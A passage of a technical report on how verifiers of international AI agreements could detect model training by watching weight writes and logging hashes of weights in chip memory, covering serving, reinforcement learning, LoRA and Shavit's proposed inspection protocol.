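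DiLoCo could still lengthen the interval between weight writes indirectly. Suppose Arcee had split its 2,048 chips into eight workers and given each the full batch of 134 million tokens. Each worker would have an eighth of the computing power, so a step would take about three minutes instead of 22.5 seconds. For the same total data, each worker would also take an eighth as many steps, and the averaging would have to make up for the missing steps. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* cites earlier work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same compute, so gaps of a few minutes between writes are plausible. The weights would still be rewritten far more often than a server replaces its model.

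### Effects on writes and cost

The amounts in this table are for the 8-billion-parameter example, except in the row on larger batches, which uses the estimates for Trinity.

| Technique | Writes to the weights | Total writes to memory | Cost to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient accumulation, 16 micro-batches | one sixteenth as many | fall from 144 to 39 GB per micro-batch, never below 32 GB | none, if the batch size is one the operator would use anyway |
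| Dividing the optimizer state among 64 chips | full rewrite at every step, as before | fall from 112 to 17.5 GB per chip and step | little, and it frees memory |
| Dividing everything among 64 chips | each chip rewrites its share, 0.25 GB, at every step | 1.75 GB per chip and step, plus about 32 GB of borrowed weights per micro-batch | more network traffic |
| Batches beyond the critical size | fewer, but at least 53,000 rewrites in a run like Trinity's | activation and gradient writes grow with the extra data | 1.7 times the compute at one step a minute, 67 times at one an hour |
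| DiLoCo | full rewrite at every inner step, plus one at every outer step | slightly more than in ordinary training | worse results as synchronization becomes rarer |

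## Servers whose weights change while they generate text

A large pretraining run rewrites all its weights every few seconds or minutes, while an ordinary server almost never does. But servers that aren't being used for training still write weights when they load a model or move parts of it between chips. In reinforcement learning, chips that only generate text receive new weights after every update, although most of the values are unchanged. Some training methods hardly write to the main weights.

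### Honest writes in ordinary service

Loading a model rewrites all of a server's weights. A server that offers more models than fit in its memory does this each time it swaps models, usually hours apart, according to Legtchenko and colleagues. The new weights come from a file that existed before the swap, so a verifier who has the file should be able to check the weights against it.

But the hash of the file would usually differ from the hash of the memory. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software that loads a model may split, fuse, pad, transpose or convert blocks of weights. The serving program vLLM, for example, fuses three attention matrices into one and divides a model's experts among several chips. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes serving software that interleaves weights to suit the chip's arithmetic units. The bytes in memory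 therefore depend on the file, the software version, the number of chips and the number format. A verifier would have to run the same loader with the same settings and hash the result, so the operator would have to disclose those settings.

Servers also load LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a model for one customer or task. A server can keep one main model in memory and fetch adapters when requests need them, perhaps many times an hour. For the 8-billion-parameter example model, an adapter of a common size takes up 84 MB. The chip writes it alongside the main weights, which don't change.

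Servers that run mixture-of-experts models may also write weights to balance load. Some experts are used more than others, and the chips that hold them become overloaded while the rest wait. The Chinese lab DeepSeek serves its large model DeepSeek-V3 with extra copies of the busiest experts and adjusts the selection periodically, for example every ten minutes, according to the model's technical report, which is quoted in the blog post *DeepSeek group-limited expert routing和负载均衡*. During prefill, each chip holds one extra expert besides its eight regular ones. The serving program SGLang includes a similar balancer, according to NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang*.

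Impala's blog post *Wide‑EP Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) Serving (Part 3/3)* estimates that one extra expert takes up about 2.4 GB per chip, counting its weights in all of the model's layers. Its example settings for vLLM rebalance the experts every 3,000 decode steps, which would be every two and a half minutes at 50 milliseconds per step. DeepSeek's balancer also rearranges the regular experts within each server, so if all nine experts on a chip changed places, the chip would write about 22 GB. A server that does no training could therefore write weights about as often as a slow training run.

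These writes are easier to explain because everything the chip writes should match some part of the original file. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes the extra experts as replicas of experts the model already has. A single hash of the chip's memory would change with every rearrangement, but a list with a separate hash for each expert in each layer would still work.

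Finally, a server whose chip has too little memory can use offloading, which keeps weights in the host computer's memory and copies each layer to the chip when it is needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, assumes about 30 GB per second for PCIe, the usual connection between a chip and its host. At that rate, if the example server offloaded the whole model, it would write 16 GB of weights at each decode step, or roughly every half second. These writes would be more frequent than the optimizer steps of any large run in the previous section, but the bytes would be the same every time.

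| Reason for the write | How often | Amount per chip | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading or swapping a model | usually hours apart | 16 GB in the example | an existing file, rearranged by the loader |
| Loading an adapter | when a request needs it | 84 MB in the example | an existing adapter file |
| Balancing experts, DeepSeek-V3 | about every 10 minutes | 2.4 GB per expert | parts of the original file in new places |
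| Offloading the whole model | every decode step | 16 GB in the example | the same bytes each time |

### Rollout servers in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and an optimizer changes the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating rollouts involves ordinary prefill and decode, and large runs often generate them on separate chips with ordinary serving software. The training chips send those chips the new weights after each update.

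*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes such a run. It trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, on programming tasks. Eight GPUs did the training and 24 generated rollouts. Each full cycle took 22.4 minutes on average. In that time, the system collected about 1,400 rollouts and trained on about 1,000 of them. The trainer then sent 260 GB of new weights to the rollout servers. Each group of four rollout GPUs holds a full copy of the model, so each GPU wrote roughly 65 GB. Text generation paused during the transfer, which took 18.6 seconds on average.

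Three quarters of the GPUs in this run therefore never performed a backward pass or an optimizer step, yet their weights changed every 22 minutes. A verifier who mistook each full rewrite of their weights for an optimizer step would still correctly conclude that training was going on.

The eight training GPUs are also unusual, because the optimizer's data did not fit in their memory. Yao and He moved the 32-bit master weights, the gradients and the running averages to the host computer, about 172 GiB for each GPU. During the optimizer step, which takes 12 seconds per cycle, each block of weights passes through a GPU and returns to the host. The GPUs also fetch weights as they need them in the forward and backward passes, so their memory has no fixed region where a verifier could wait for new weights to appear. It does have a gradient buffer, where the experts' gradients build up to about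 60 GB per GPU until the batch is complete.

Yao and He also froze parts of the model, including the first two layers and a 95 GiB table that supplies extra data about short word sequences. The optimizer never changes these weights, and the trainer never sends the table to the rollout servers. A verifier who checked only the table would find the same hash throughout the run.

Other systems update their rollout servers at very different intervals. In *What Broke & Why*, generating a set of rollouts takes about 11 seconds, so new weights arrive several times a minute. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a programming model from the company Cursor, the trainer sent out new weights after every training step. These intervals overlap with those of ordinary inference, since DeepSeek's balancer writes weights about every ten minutes.

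Transfer time depends mostly on the network and the software. *WeightBridge*, by researchers at Meta and Harvard, reports that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weight transfers. Its method cut the transfer for a 30-billion-parameter model from 3.57 to 0.18 seconds. The method in *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 0.34 seconds for a model of the same size. In *Laminar* (2025), the training chips send the weights to a relay and can continue after 0.64 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model, or 1.40 seconds with 72 billion.

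Transfers between distant data centers are much slower. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run in which each update of a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes to reach the rollout servers. For a trillion-parameter model, Jiang, Li and colleagues measured a transfer time of 87.5 minutes between two of Amazon's cloud regions.

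| Source | Parameters | Connection | Time to transfer all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Hsia and colleagues | 30 billion | within a cluster | 0.18 seconds |
| Xiao and colleagues | 30 billion | within a cluster | 0.34 seconds |
| Yao and He | 125 billion | within a cluster | 18.6 seconds |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, citing an earlier run | 32 billion | between distant sites | 14 minutes |
| Jiang, Li and colleagues | 1 trillion | between cloud regions | 87.5 minutes |

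The same chips can also switch between serving customers and generating rollouts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one software library that handles both. *ROSE* (2026) uses spare capacity on chips that serve customers to generate rollouts. Adding 16 such chips to eight dedicated ones made rollouts 1.69 times as fast. An operator's declaration that a chip serves customers may therefore be true for only part of the day.

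The Laguna system's rollout servers reset their KV cache with each weight update so that they never combine entries computed with different weights. The reset leaves another trace in memory, but a server that swaps models also has to clear its cache.

### How many stored values change

A rollout server may receive billions of weights that are nearly all identical to the ones it already has. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed over the entire run. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. When the researchers repeated the training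 but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

They counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits. On a different set of models, it found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, but the share of unchanged weights can be much lower than the original result suggests.

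The share of weights that stay unchanged is higher from one update to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky measured five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found about 99% of the stored weights unchanged at each step. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, so the optimizer was not skipping them. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that each update to a 30-billion-parameter model changed over 99% of the 32-bit master weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit working weights.

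The difference comes from rounding. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, has only 7 bits for the digits of a number after the leading one. Between 1/128 and 1/64, a range that includes 0.01, it offers 128 evenly spaced values. The gap between neighbors is

(1/64 − 1/128) / 128 = 1/16,384 ≈ 0.000061

Suppose the master copy of a weight is 0.01. The nearest bfloat16 value is about 0.010010, so the working weight takes that value. If the optimizer adds 0.000001 at every step, the working weight doesn't change until the master copy passes the midpoint between 0.010010 and the next bfloat16 value, 0.010071.

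| Updates so far | 32-bit master copy | 16-bit working weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010000 | 0.010010 |
| 1 | 0.010001 | 0.010010 |
| 40 | 0.010040 | 0.010010 |
| 41 | 0.010041 | 0.010071 |

The first 40 updates are not lost, because the master copy adds them up.

The example also gives a rough estimate of how many weights should change. If many weights near 0.01 each move by 0.000001, about one in 61 (1.6%) will cross a midpoint at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between 0.0098 and 0.0177, so 0.01 is a typical size. The learning rate sets the approximate size of Adam's updates. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Jiang, Li and colleagues measured changes in 0.6% to 1.2% of the weights of six models. The estimate is a little higher, perhaps because real updates are often smaller than the learning rate.

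Other number formats round more or less coarsely. For one reinforcement learning method, Hu and colleagues report these averages:

| Format of the weights | Values changed by one update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit, FP16 | 2.43% |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 0.07% |

The effect depends on small updates. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, learning rates in reinforcement learning are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining, so pretraining should change far more of the stored weights at each step. They also warn that their results may not hold for optimizers other than Adam, such as Muon. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

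A change in 0.6% of the weights is more than enough for a verifier who compares hashes, since it comes to 48 million weights in the 8-billion-parameter example. The changes are also widely spread, which helps if the verifier hashes only a sample of blocks. Hu and colleagues found that about 94% of the weight matrices and other blocks contained at least one change after each update, and that 98% of the expert matrices changed in all ten consecutive updates they tracked.

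The number of writes a verifier counts can depend on which chip they watch. On a training chip, the optimizer step rewrites all the working weights, including the 99% whose values don't change. A rollout server can also rewrite all its weights, or it can receive a list of changes and write only those. Hu et al. and Jiang, Li et al. describe servers that write the changed values directly over the old ones.

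In the example, the 48 million new values amount to only 96 MB, but the chip would have to write more than that because HBM moves data in 32-byte pieces, each holding 16 weights. If the changes were spread at random, about 9% of the pieces would contain at least one, and the chip would write 1.5 GB. That is still less than a tenth of a full rewrite, so a monitor that reacts only to full rewrites would miss it.

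Operators use such lists because they make transfers smaller and faster. In a live run over the public internet, Miahi and Belilovsky sent an average of 108 MB per update for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14 GB for all the weights. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports 2.5 to 2.9 GB instead of 44.5 GB for a 30-billion-parameter model. The method in *ROSE* cut the transfer time for a 32-billion-parameter model from 65 to 21 seconds. Network traffic is therefore also a weaker sign of a weight update than the model's size would suggest.

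### LoRA: training a small addition

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the main weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + B × A

where A and B are the trained matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as W. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires more weights.

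The next table is for Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix. It uses the same 14 bytes of writes per trained parameter as the earlier example.

| What the operator trains | Trained weights | Share of the model's size | 16-bit copy | Writes per optimizer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 2.6 million | 0.03% | 5 MB | 37 MB |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 42 million | 0.5% | 84 MB | 590 MB |
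| All weights | 8 billion | 100% | 16 GB | 112 GB |

The main weights receive no writes during such a run, so their hash stays the same. Hu and colleagues note that nearly every value in an adapter changes at each update, so a hash of the adapter would reveal the update. But the verifier first has to learn that the adapter exists and where it is.

The total amount written would not reveal that a server is training a small adapter. At rank 1, one optimizer step writes about as much as four or five decode steps with 64 users. The chip still has to run a backward pass through the model, so the verifier may have to look for signs of that pass in the chip's power use or other readings. Later experiments attempt this for disguised LoRA runs.

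A verifier might not worry about this method if it could produce only minor adjustments. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. In their own experiments, however, Zhu and colleagues found that the higher learning rates adapters often need to keep up with full training could destabilize the run and make it collapse early.

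After training, the operator can keep the adapter separate or add B × A to the main weights in one full rewrite, much like loading a new model.

### Evolution strategies: training with forward passes

Evolution strategies improve a model without computing gradients. The software adds a small random change to the weights, lets the changed model attempt some tasks and scores the result. It repeats this with many different random changes, then moves the weights toward the ones that scored well:

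W(t+1) = W(t) + α × (R₁ × ε₁ + … + R_N × ε_N) / N

Each ε is a full set of random changes, R is its score relative to the average, N is the number of sets and α controls the step size. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method for games and simulated robots in 2017. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues applied it to language models with billions of parameters, using about 30 sets of random changes per update.

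There is no backward pass, no gradient buffer and, in this simple form, no optimizer state, so several signs of ordinary training are missing. However, the weights may be rewritten more often than in ordinary training. The obvious way to test a random change is to add it to the resident weights, run the model and subtract it again. Testing 30 sets of changes this way takes 60 full rewrites, followed by one more to apply the lasting update. In the example, the chip would write 976 GB of weights per update.

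In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues proposed instead using random changes that are low-rank, like LoRA adapters. A chip can then apply many of them alongside the same main weights and rewrite those weights only once per update. To a verifier, the chip would look much like a server that has many adapters and changes its model as often as a rollout server does. Unlike a rollout server, it doesn't need another chip to run a gradient-based optimizer.

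### Learning from users

Developers can also train a model on its work for real customers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with the model in its code editor. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions and turns their reactions into scores. It then updates the weights, tests the new version and puts it into service. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can replace the model several times a day.

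The chips that answer customers then do the same job as rollout servers, without any artificial tasks. Their weights change about as often as those of a server that occasionally swaps models. A verifier could not tell these two kinds of server apart by how often their weights change or by whether their requests come from real customers.

Training can also happen within a single request. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights while it reads the user's text, so that it can later use what it has read. Tandon and colleagues described a language model that does this in late 2025. If a commercial server worked this way, it would write new weights during prefill as a normal part of serving, and the values of those weights would depend on the user's text.

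Qwen3.8-Flash-Next does something similar on a smaller scale. In 36 of its 48 layers, it replaces the growing KV cache with fixed-size tables that it revises after every token. These tables are not weights, but the chip reads and overwrites them in place, much as it would a gradient buffer. Yao and He mention 48 heads per layer and 32-bit numbers. If each head's table is 128 by 128, as in earlier Qwen models, the tables take up 113 MB per session. Each group of four GPUs in their run generated text for about 77 sessions at a time, so each GPU would rewrite around 2.2 GB at every decode step. A verifier looking for gradient buffers would need to know the model's design to distinguish them from these tables.

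### Matching changes to declared files

If an operator declares the files it will use and gives the verifier their hashes in advance, the verifier could check most honest writes. A swapped model should match its file once the verifier has repeated the loader's processing. A relocated expert should match the same expert in the original file, and an offloaded layer should come back unchanged. If the operator merges a declared adapter into a declared model, the verifier can repeat the addition.

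Operators of rollout servers would have to declare a new version after every update. The technology for this already exists. In the live run by Miahi and Belilovsky, the software checked every transfer with a checksum, and every copy matched the trainer's weights exactly. A verifier could start from a declared model and follow the same chain of updates. But each match would confirm only that the server had received the declared version. It would not show how much computing went into that version or what the training was for.

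The weights on a training chip are harder to match, because most versions are never saved. Yao and He saved a full copy of the model every 15 steps, and the K2-Horizon team saved one every 250. Between those points, a verifier could check the weights only by repeating the training with the same data and settings. Weights that change within a single request are hard to check for the same reason, and checking them would also require the user's text.

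| Change | What the verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Model swap | the declared file, after repeating the loader's work |
| Adapter load | the declared adapter file |
| Moved expert or offloaded layer | the same part of the original file |
| Rollout server's new weights | a new file from the trainer, if the operator declares each version |
| Optimizer step on all weights or an adapter | saved copies only, unless the verifier repeats the training |
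| Evolution strategies | saved copies, or a recalculation from the random changes and scores |
| Test-time training | nothing, unless the verifier repeats the calculation with the user's text |

Even when every version on a rollout server matches a declared file, the sequence of files is evidence of training. A verifier who could compare their contents would find that each file differs from the one before in perhaps 1% of its values, whereas two unrelated models would differ in almost all of them. The comparison would show that an optimizer is producing the files, but not where it is running. During the training of Composer 2, for example, rollout servers in the United States and Europe downloaded their updates from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the chips that produced them.

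## Logging hashes of the weights on each chip

To match a chip's weights with a declared file or a training record, a verifier needs reliable evidence of what the chip's memory held at a given time. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors could later ask the operator to account for any hash in the log.

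### The protocol

In a large training run, each chip's part of the model, or shard, changes at every optimizer step, so its exact values depend on all the training up to that point. Shavit's protocol uses this as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) briefly freezes the chip. Shavit's calculations assume that this happens once every ten days on average.
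2. The firmware copies the shard to the host computer, which saves it in the operator's own storage.
3. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard. It either writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.
4. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the code, the settings, the data in order and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
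5. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for physical tampering.
6. For each hash in those logs, the operator provides the saved shard and the transcript that led to it. A computing cluster that both sides trust, and that cannot send data out, repeats short segments of the training and checks that the results come close to the saved weights.
7. If the transcript holds up, the verifier uses it to check whether the run followed the rules.

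The snapshots have to happen at random times because the operator could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each one. Once the hash is logged, the operator can't replace the saved shard undetected, because finding other weights with the same hash is practically impossible. Repeating the training only has to produce weights close to the saved ones, because hardware noise makes even two correct repetitions produce different weights.

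Step 6 is the least developed. Researchers have defeated a similar earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, with forged records, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. For example, an operator could falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random starting weights of a new run. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can check them. This requirement also makes it harder to pass off one long run as many short ones. The operator could also log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights a snapshot will capture. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run.

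### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the inspectors only have to find one of the chips involved. Suppose the operator owns C chips and uses K of them for the run. Each chip takes r snapshots per day, and inspectors come every T days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and has a snapshot to show for it is

q = (K / C) × (1 − e^(−r × T))

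With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, the term in the second bracket is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to check

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips over the course of the run.

Take the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. At its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an NVIDIA H100 needs about 11,600 days for that much computing, so 32 chips could do it in a year. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, q is 0.0003, and a 90% chance of catching the run requires about 7,600 inspections during the year. Shavit gives these figures for other runs, also for a 90% chance:

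| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year among 100,000 chips | Among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Hypothetical Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Hypothetical Chinchilla with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

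Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Real runs also fall short of peak speed and need more chips than the table assumes, so the verifier needs fewer inspections. But a snapshot from before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the listed size, and a verifier who wants to enforce a limit exactly has to use half that limit in the calculation. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the operator's overall chance of being detected by less than 5%, because there are more rounds of inspections, although each is less likely to find one of the chips.

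Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Taking snapshots can slow training, because all the chips in a synchronized run may have to wait while one of them copies its weights. At the 30 GB per second assumed earlier for the connection to the host, copying 16 GB takes about half a second. A run on 2,048 chips, like Trinity's, would pause about 205 times a day and lose 0.13% of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would pause 10,000 times a day and lose 6%. Taking a tenth as many snapshots would reduce that loss to 0.6%, but inspectors would then have to check 3.7 times as many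 chips.

### Finding the weights in memory

The firmware has to locate the weights before it can hash them. Shavit calls this an obstacle, because different training programs store weights in different regions of memory. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), whose system *Sentry* checks models as they are loaded onto a GPU, explain that common AI software such as PyTorch puts each block of weights wherever it finds free space. Each block is in one piece, but the layers of a model can be scattered across the memory. The program that runs the model keeps a list of the blocks, but the firmware does not have this list.

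The operator could provide the list, but might direct the firmware to a set of weights that never changes. Shavit suggests two ways to check the list. The firmware could log the claimed regions and a copy of the compiled code running on the chip. Inspectors would later match that code to the operator's source code and work out where the code stores weights. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could examine and sign all code in advance, and the chip would run only signed code. The first approach may require the operator to reveal source code, or may require a more complicated procedure for checking it in secret. Shavit describes the second as more invasive.

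Both approaches assume that the chip is running a neural network. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no weights to log. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training and concluded that, until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. The log could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the remaining chips.

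### Later assessments

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue by Scher and Thiergart, has separate entries for Shavit's on-chip weight log and for the more general idea of watching for changes to weights. It rates both as of medium feasibility, with one to five years of development, but leaves the implementation and reliability of the general idea open. The ratings are rough estimates that do not come from experiments. Periodic hashing is one possible implementation of the general idea, and its reliability depends on whether the verifier can trust the list of weight regions and the firmware that reads them.

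The firmware is a serious concern when the operator is a government. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterward. The catalogue describes another option, in which a separate secure processor could take the memory snapshots. The processor would sit in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The catalogue estimates that one version could be ready for existing chips within two years. It also lists another test for transcripts, checking whether a saved copy of the model has memorized the data it had supposedly just trained on.

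*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which uses functions built into the chip. Others use devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors. An operator who defeated the chip's log would still have to get past those devices.

### Checking a server that should not change

Hashes are easier to use when the operator declares that a chip only serves an approved model. The verifier doesn't need a training transcript or a trusted cluster to repeat the training. Every hash should match that of the approved model, and any difference needs an explanation. Shavit mentions inference in a footnote as a particularly straightforward case.

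As the previous section explained, the verifier first has to reproduce what the loading software does to the weights. Gan and Ghodsi solve part of this problem with software that uses a table of addresses to hash the layers in the model's own order, so their location in memory doesn't affect the hash. The software produced identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU. The hash would still change if the loader merged or converted blocks of weights.

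A single hash of the whole model shows that something changed, while a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can also show which parts changed. The software divides the weights into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes. The 16 GB of weights in the running example make 1,953,125 blocks, and 21 rounds of pairing reduce them to the root. At 32 bytes each, the block hashes take up 62.5 MB.

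Changing any weight changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, up to the root. The verifier can find the changed blocks by following the differences down the tree. To check a single block, the verifier needs only the root, the block and the 21 neighboring hashes along its path (672 bytes in total for the hashes). The chip can hash many blocks at the same time. NVIDIA's *cuPQC-Hash*, a software library for GPUs, supports trees of up to 2²⁴ blocks. At 8,192 bytes per block, a tree of that size could cover 137 GB, nearly all of an H200's memory.

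Gan and Ghodsi's software can also hash each layer separately, which they suggest for auditing fine-tuning that changes only some layers. In Yao and He's reinforcement learning run, for example, the hashes of the frozen layers should stay the same from start to finish while others change.

If the verifier doesn't fully trust the firmware, a correct hash is weak evidence, because the operator could compute it once and send it again at every check. To prevent this, the verifier can send a new random number each time and ask for a hash of that number combined with the weights. The operator cannot prepare this hash in advance, but the verifier needs a copy of the weights or a set of precomputed answers to check it.

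The verifier can also ask for randomly chosen blocks and check them against the root. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) uses random blocks in a similar way to let customers check that a storage company still has their files. The customer keeps only a small, fixed amount of data, and the company doesn't have to read or send the whole file. It doesn't matter where the storage company keeps the file, but a verifier of AI chips needs to know that the weights are in the chip's memory and not just on a disk nearby. The answer therefore has to come from trusted firmware or arrive too quickly for the operator to have fetched the data from elsewhere.

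### Time and sampling

Reading the 16 GB model from the H200's memory at 4.8 terabytes per second takes at least 3.3 milliseconds. Hashing it takes longer. For 8-kilobyte messages on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU, NVIDIA reports hashing speeds of 388 to 891 GB per second, depending on the type of hash. At those speeds, the H200 would need 18 to 41 milliseconds to hash the model.

At 41 milliseconds per check, checking once a minute would take up 0.07% of the chip's time, and checking once an hour about 0.001%. Checking before every decode step would be far too slow. A step takes only 7 milliseconds in the example, so the server would produce text at between a seventh and a quarter of its normal speed.

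The method also needs little extra memory if the software hashes the weights in place. For GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, Gan and Ghodsi's software needed 54 MB. Copying all the layers into one continuous region first took another 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself. Depending on the model and the type of hash, their fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary signing software on the CPU.

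A verifier who wants to read less can check a random sample of blocks. If a share f of the blocks has changed, the chance that a sample of n blocks contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the blocks have changed (f = 1%), a random sample of 459 blocks (n = 459) has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Those 459 blocks contain less than 4 MB of weights. The sample size needed depends on the share of blocks that changed and hardly at all on the size of the model.

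| Share of blocks changed | Random blocks needed for 99% detection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 94% or more | 1 or 2 | an optimizer step on all weights |
| 10% | 44 | |
| 2.7% | 168 | training one of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B |
| 1% | 459 | |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | |

Reinforcement learning belongs in the first row, even though an update may change only 0.6% of the 16-bit weights. Each block holds 4,096 weights, so if the changes are spread at random, the chance that a block contains none of them is 0.994^4,096, or about one in 50 billion. Hu and colleagues found that about 6% of the parameter groups stayed the same, but a sample of two blocks would usually be enough to detect an update.

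Sampling is bad at detecting tiny changes. If only one of nearly two million blocks differs, the verifier has to hash almost all of them to find it. Training doesn't normally produce such small changes, but memory faults and certain attacks do.

### Systems that check weights for bit flips

Computer security researchers have already built systems that check a model's weights while it runs, to defend against attacks that corrupt the model by flipping individual bits in memory. The best-known technique, Rowhammer, accesses certain rows of DRAM so often that bits in neighboring rows change. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) showed that ten well-chosen bit flips can reduce the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image recognition model, from about 70% to 0.18%.

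Their defense divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and stores two bits derived from the sum. During inference, it recomputes the bits and compares them with the stored ones. In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) instead compute an 8-bit hash for each of a few layers, chosen because changes there would do the most damage. They attacked each of six image models 50 times.

| System | What it checks | Detection | Added running time |
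|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Rakin and colleagues | two bits for every group of weights | about 9.6 of 10 bit flips in ResNet-18 | 1.8% for ResNet-18 and 5.3% for the smaller ResNet-20, in simulation |
| Javaheripi and Koushanfar | an 8-bit hash for each of one to five layers | all attacks, with no false alarms | under 1%, measured on a small embedded computer |

These results suggest that frequent checks can take little compute, but the models were tiny compared with language models, and the methods were designed to detect the few large changes of a bit-flip attack rather than the very many small changes of training. RADAR concentrates on the most significant bit of each weight. If a training step changed a few weights in a group by the smallest possible amount, the group's two bits would usually stay the same. But ResNet-18 has more than 22,000 groups, so the bits of some groups would probably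 still change and reveal the training step.

HASHTAG is better suited to detecting training. If several weights in a layer change, the layer's 8-bit hash has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same. HASHTAG checks five layers, and if all five change, the chance that it misses the change is about one in a trillion. But it would miss training that didn't change any of those layers. A full cryptographic hash of all the weights avoids both weaknesses.

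A bigger difference is who the systems are meant to protect against. RADAR and HASHTAG rely on secrets that the user stores out of the attacker's reach, and HASHTAG warns the user when it finds a change. Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that the person checking the model is honest and that any tampering happened before it reached the GPU. In arms control, the operator running the software may be the one who wants to hide something. That operator would know the secrets and could make ordinary software report whatever the verifier expects, so the published detection rates don't show how well these methods would work in that setting. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running their software in a secure enclave, a protected mode that recent NVIDIA GPUs offer, but according to the catalogue, it is unclear whether current versions could withstand a determined government.

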